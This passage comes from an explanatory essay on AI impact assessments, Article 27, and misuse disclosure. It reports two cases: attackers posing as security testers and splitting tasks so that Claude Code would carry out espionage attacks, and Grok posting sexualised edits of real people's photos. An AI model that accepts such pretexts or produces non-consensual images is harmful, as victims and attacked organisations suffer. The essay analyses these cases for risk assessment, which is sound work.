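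This is a real burden for small businesses, but it is a stronger argument against badly targeted laws than against the assessments themselves. A commenter on the essay replied that it would be irresponsible to let a system reshape a business before understanding what it does. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency likewise warns in *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025) that people may use AI without fully understanding its risks. Article 27 is also narrower than the laws Ball describes. It covers only certain deployers of high-risk systems, and it lets them reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases.

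The dentist could also borrow the planners' solution and set limits instead of predicting every use. For example, the model could handle only invoices, it could not change prices, and a person would check every form for the first month. A short assessment could cover any use within those limits. She would need another one only if she wanted to let the model set prices, and by then she would have some experience with it.

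### Two cases of real misuse

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers split the operation into small tasks and told the model that they worked for a security company running legitimate tests. Anthropic discovered the campaign in September and closed the accounts. Its report is the main source for these figures, so outsiders can't easily check them.

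Published assessments had covered this kind of misuse in general terms, but the details were harder to predict. The EU's Code, published that July, requires developers to consider large-scale cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues included espionage by states in their risk models, but their simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The campaign shows that at least one group thought the tools were worth using, though it doesn't show that the prediction was wrong on average.

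An assessment of Claude Code as a product might have come closer to predicting this misuse. Honest security testers break into systems with permission, so an assessor who asked how people would abuse a programming agent could reasonably have predicted that attackers would pretend to be testers. Anthropic both developed and deployed the product, so it was in a good position to ask. The case also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of context, because the model could not check whether the targets had agreed to be tested. They had argued that it is far easier to identify malicious users afterwards, from hundreds of requests, than to judge each request as it arrives. Anthropic caught the group in roughly this way, though only after some attacks had succeeded.

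The second case involved much less skill. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real people, mostly women but some children, so that they appeared in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted many of the results publicly, often directly under the original. The UK regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. Neither step was a finding that X had broken the law.

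This misuse was foreseeable, since Kapoor and colleagues had warned about such images in February 2024 and NIST had in January 2025. In a correction to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a model can't determine whether the person in an image has consented. They think it is worth refusing all requests for nude images, since honest users would lose much less than if models refused to write emails.

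A test of the image model alone would still have missed much of what made the episode so harmful. X supplied the photographs, let anyone request a change in one sentence, and published the result to an audience that often included the victim's friends. A private app with the same model would have had none of this built in. An assessor who listed the people affected, as Article 27 requires, would have had to include everyone with a photograph on X, even those who had never used Grok. The Commission is investigating, among other things, whether X properly assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them. That investigation is under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess such risks.

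### How much developers disclose about use

Assessors can learn from cases like these only if somebody reports them. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines what 13 organisations publish about how people use their models and what harm results. The organisations include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the researchers reviewed more than 150 documents (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*).

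The report rates the leading organisations' progress since 2025 as significant in sharing information about usage, and moderate in reporting incidents and violations of their policies. It rates the other organisations' progress on incidents as limited. Their progress on usage is unclear, because it is rated "limited" in one of the summary's tables and "moderate" in another. These ratings measure change, so an organisation could make significant progress and still disclose little.

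Outsiders now know more about what people use AI for and how it might affect jobs, but they still don't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers report sexual images of children, but Partnership on AI finds that the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Companies sometimes share security incidents voluntarily, while broader harms to users often go unreported. Partnership on AI also finds that developers that host their models can study how people use them without compromising privacy, so privacy is a weak reason to publish nothing.

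Open models are harder to track. Tanjaya and Pratt (2025), in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, list the decentralised deployment of these models as one of five main obstacles to collecting this information, along with poor incentives and a lack of common standards. They recommend research into better methods and plans for national bodies to monitor AI after release.

A count of incidents is of little value without knowing how much the model is used. If one developer reports 30 cases of attempted fraud among a million users and another reports 300 among 50 million, the second has one-fifth as many reported cases per user. The second may also be better at detecting fraud, which would make the true difference even larger. Developers should therefore publish the number of cases together with the number of users, the methods used to look for misuse, and the number of accounts examined.

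### What developers and deployers should exchange

The company can't assess the school, and the school can't test the model for hacking, so each needs information from the other. Article 27 already expects deployers to take account of what the provider of a high-risk system tells them. In the school's case the provider would be the software firm, which depends in turn on the company that made the model. The company should hand over:

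- the envelope it assessed, including the exact version of the model, the tools it had and the safeguards that were active;
- the conditions it did not test, such as control of laboratory equipment or use by children;
- the main ways the model fails, with error rates for different languages and groups where it has them;
- the safeguards that stop working if the customer changes the model or hosts it elsewhere;
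- a contact who can restrict access quickly.

It should share details that would help an attacker, such as working methods of bypassing its filters, only with the few customers who need them for testing.

In return, the software firm and the laboratory should send back:

- what they use the model for, who uses it and roughly how often;
- any data, authority or tools they plan to add;
- incidents, failed attempts at misuse and complaints, including complaints from people who don't use the product;
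- which controls people ignore or switch off in practice.

The school should not pass on pupils' conversations for this purpose. It can report that 12 pupils in 10,000 used the helper to write insults, and describe how they got round the filter, without naming anyone.

The timing of a report matters most for new connections. If the laboratory tells the company about its robot before switching it on, the company can test the model and robot together or ask for a person to approve each order. If the company first learns of the robot from an annual report, anyone with a stolen login may already have had months to use it.
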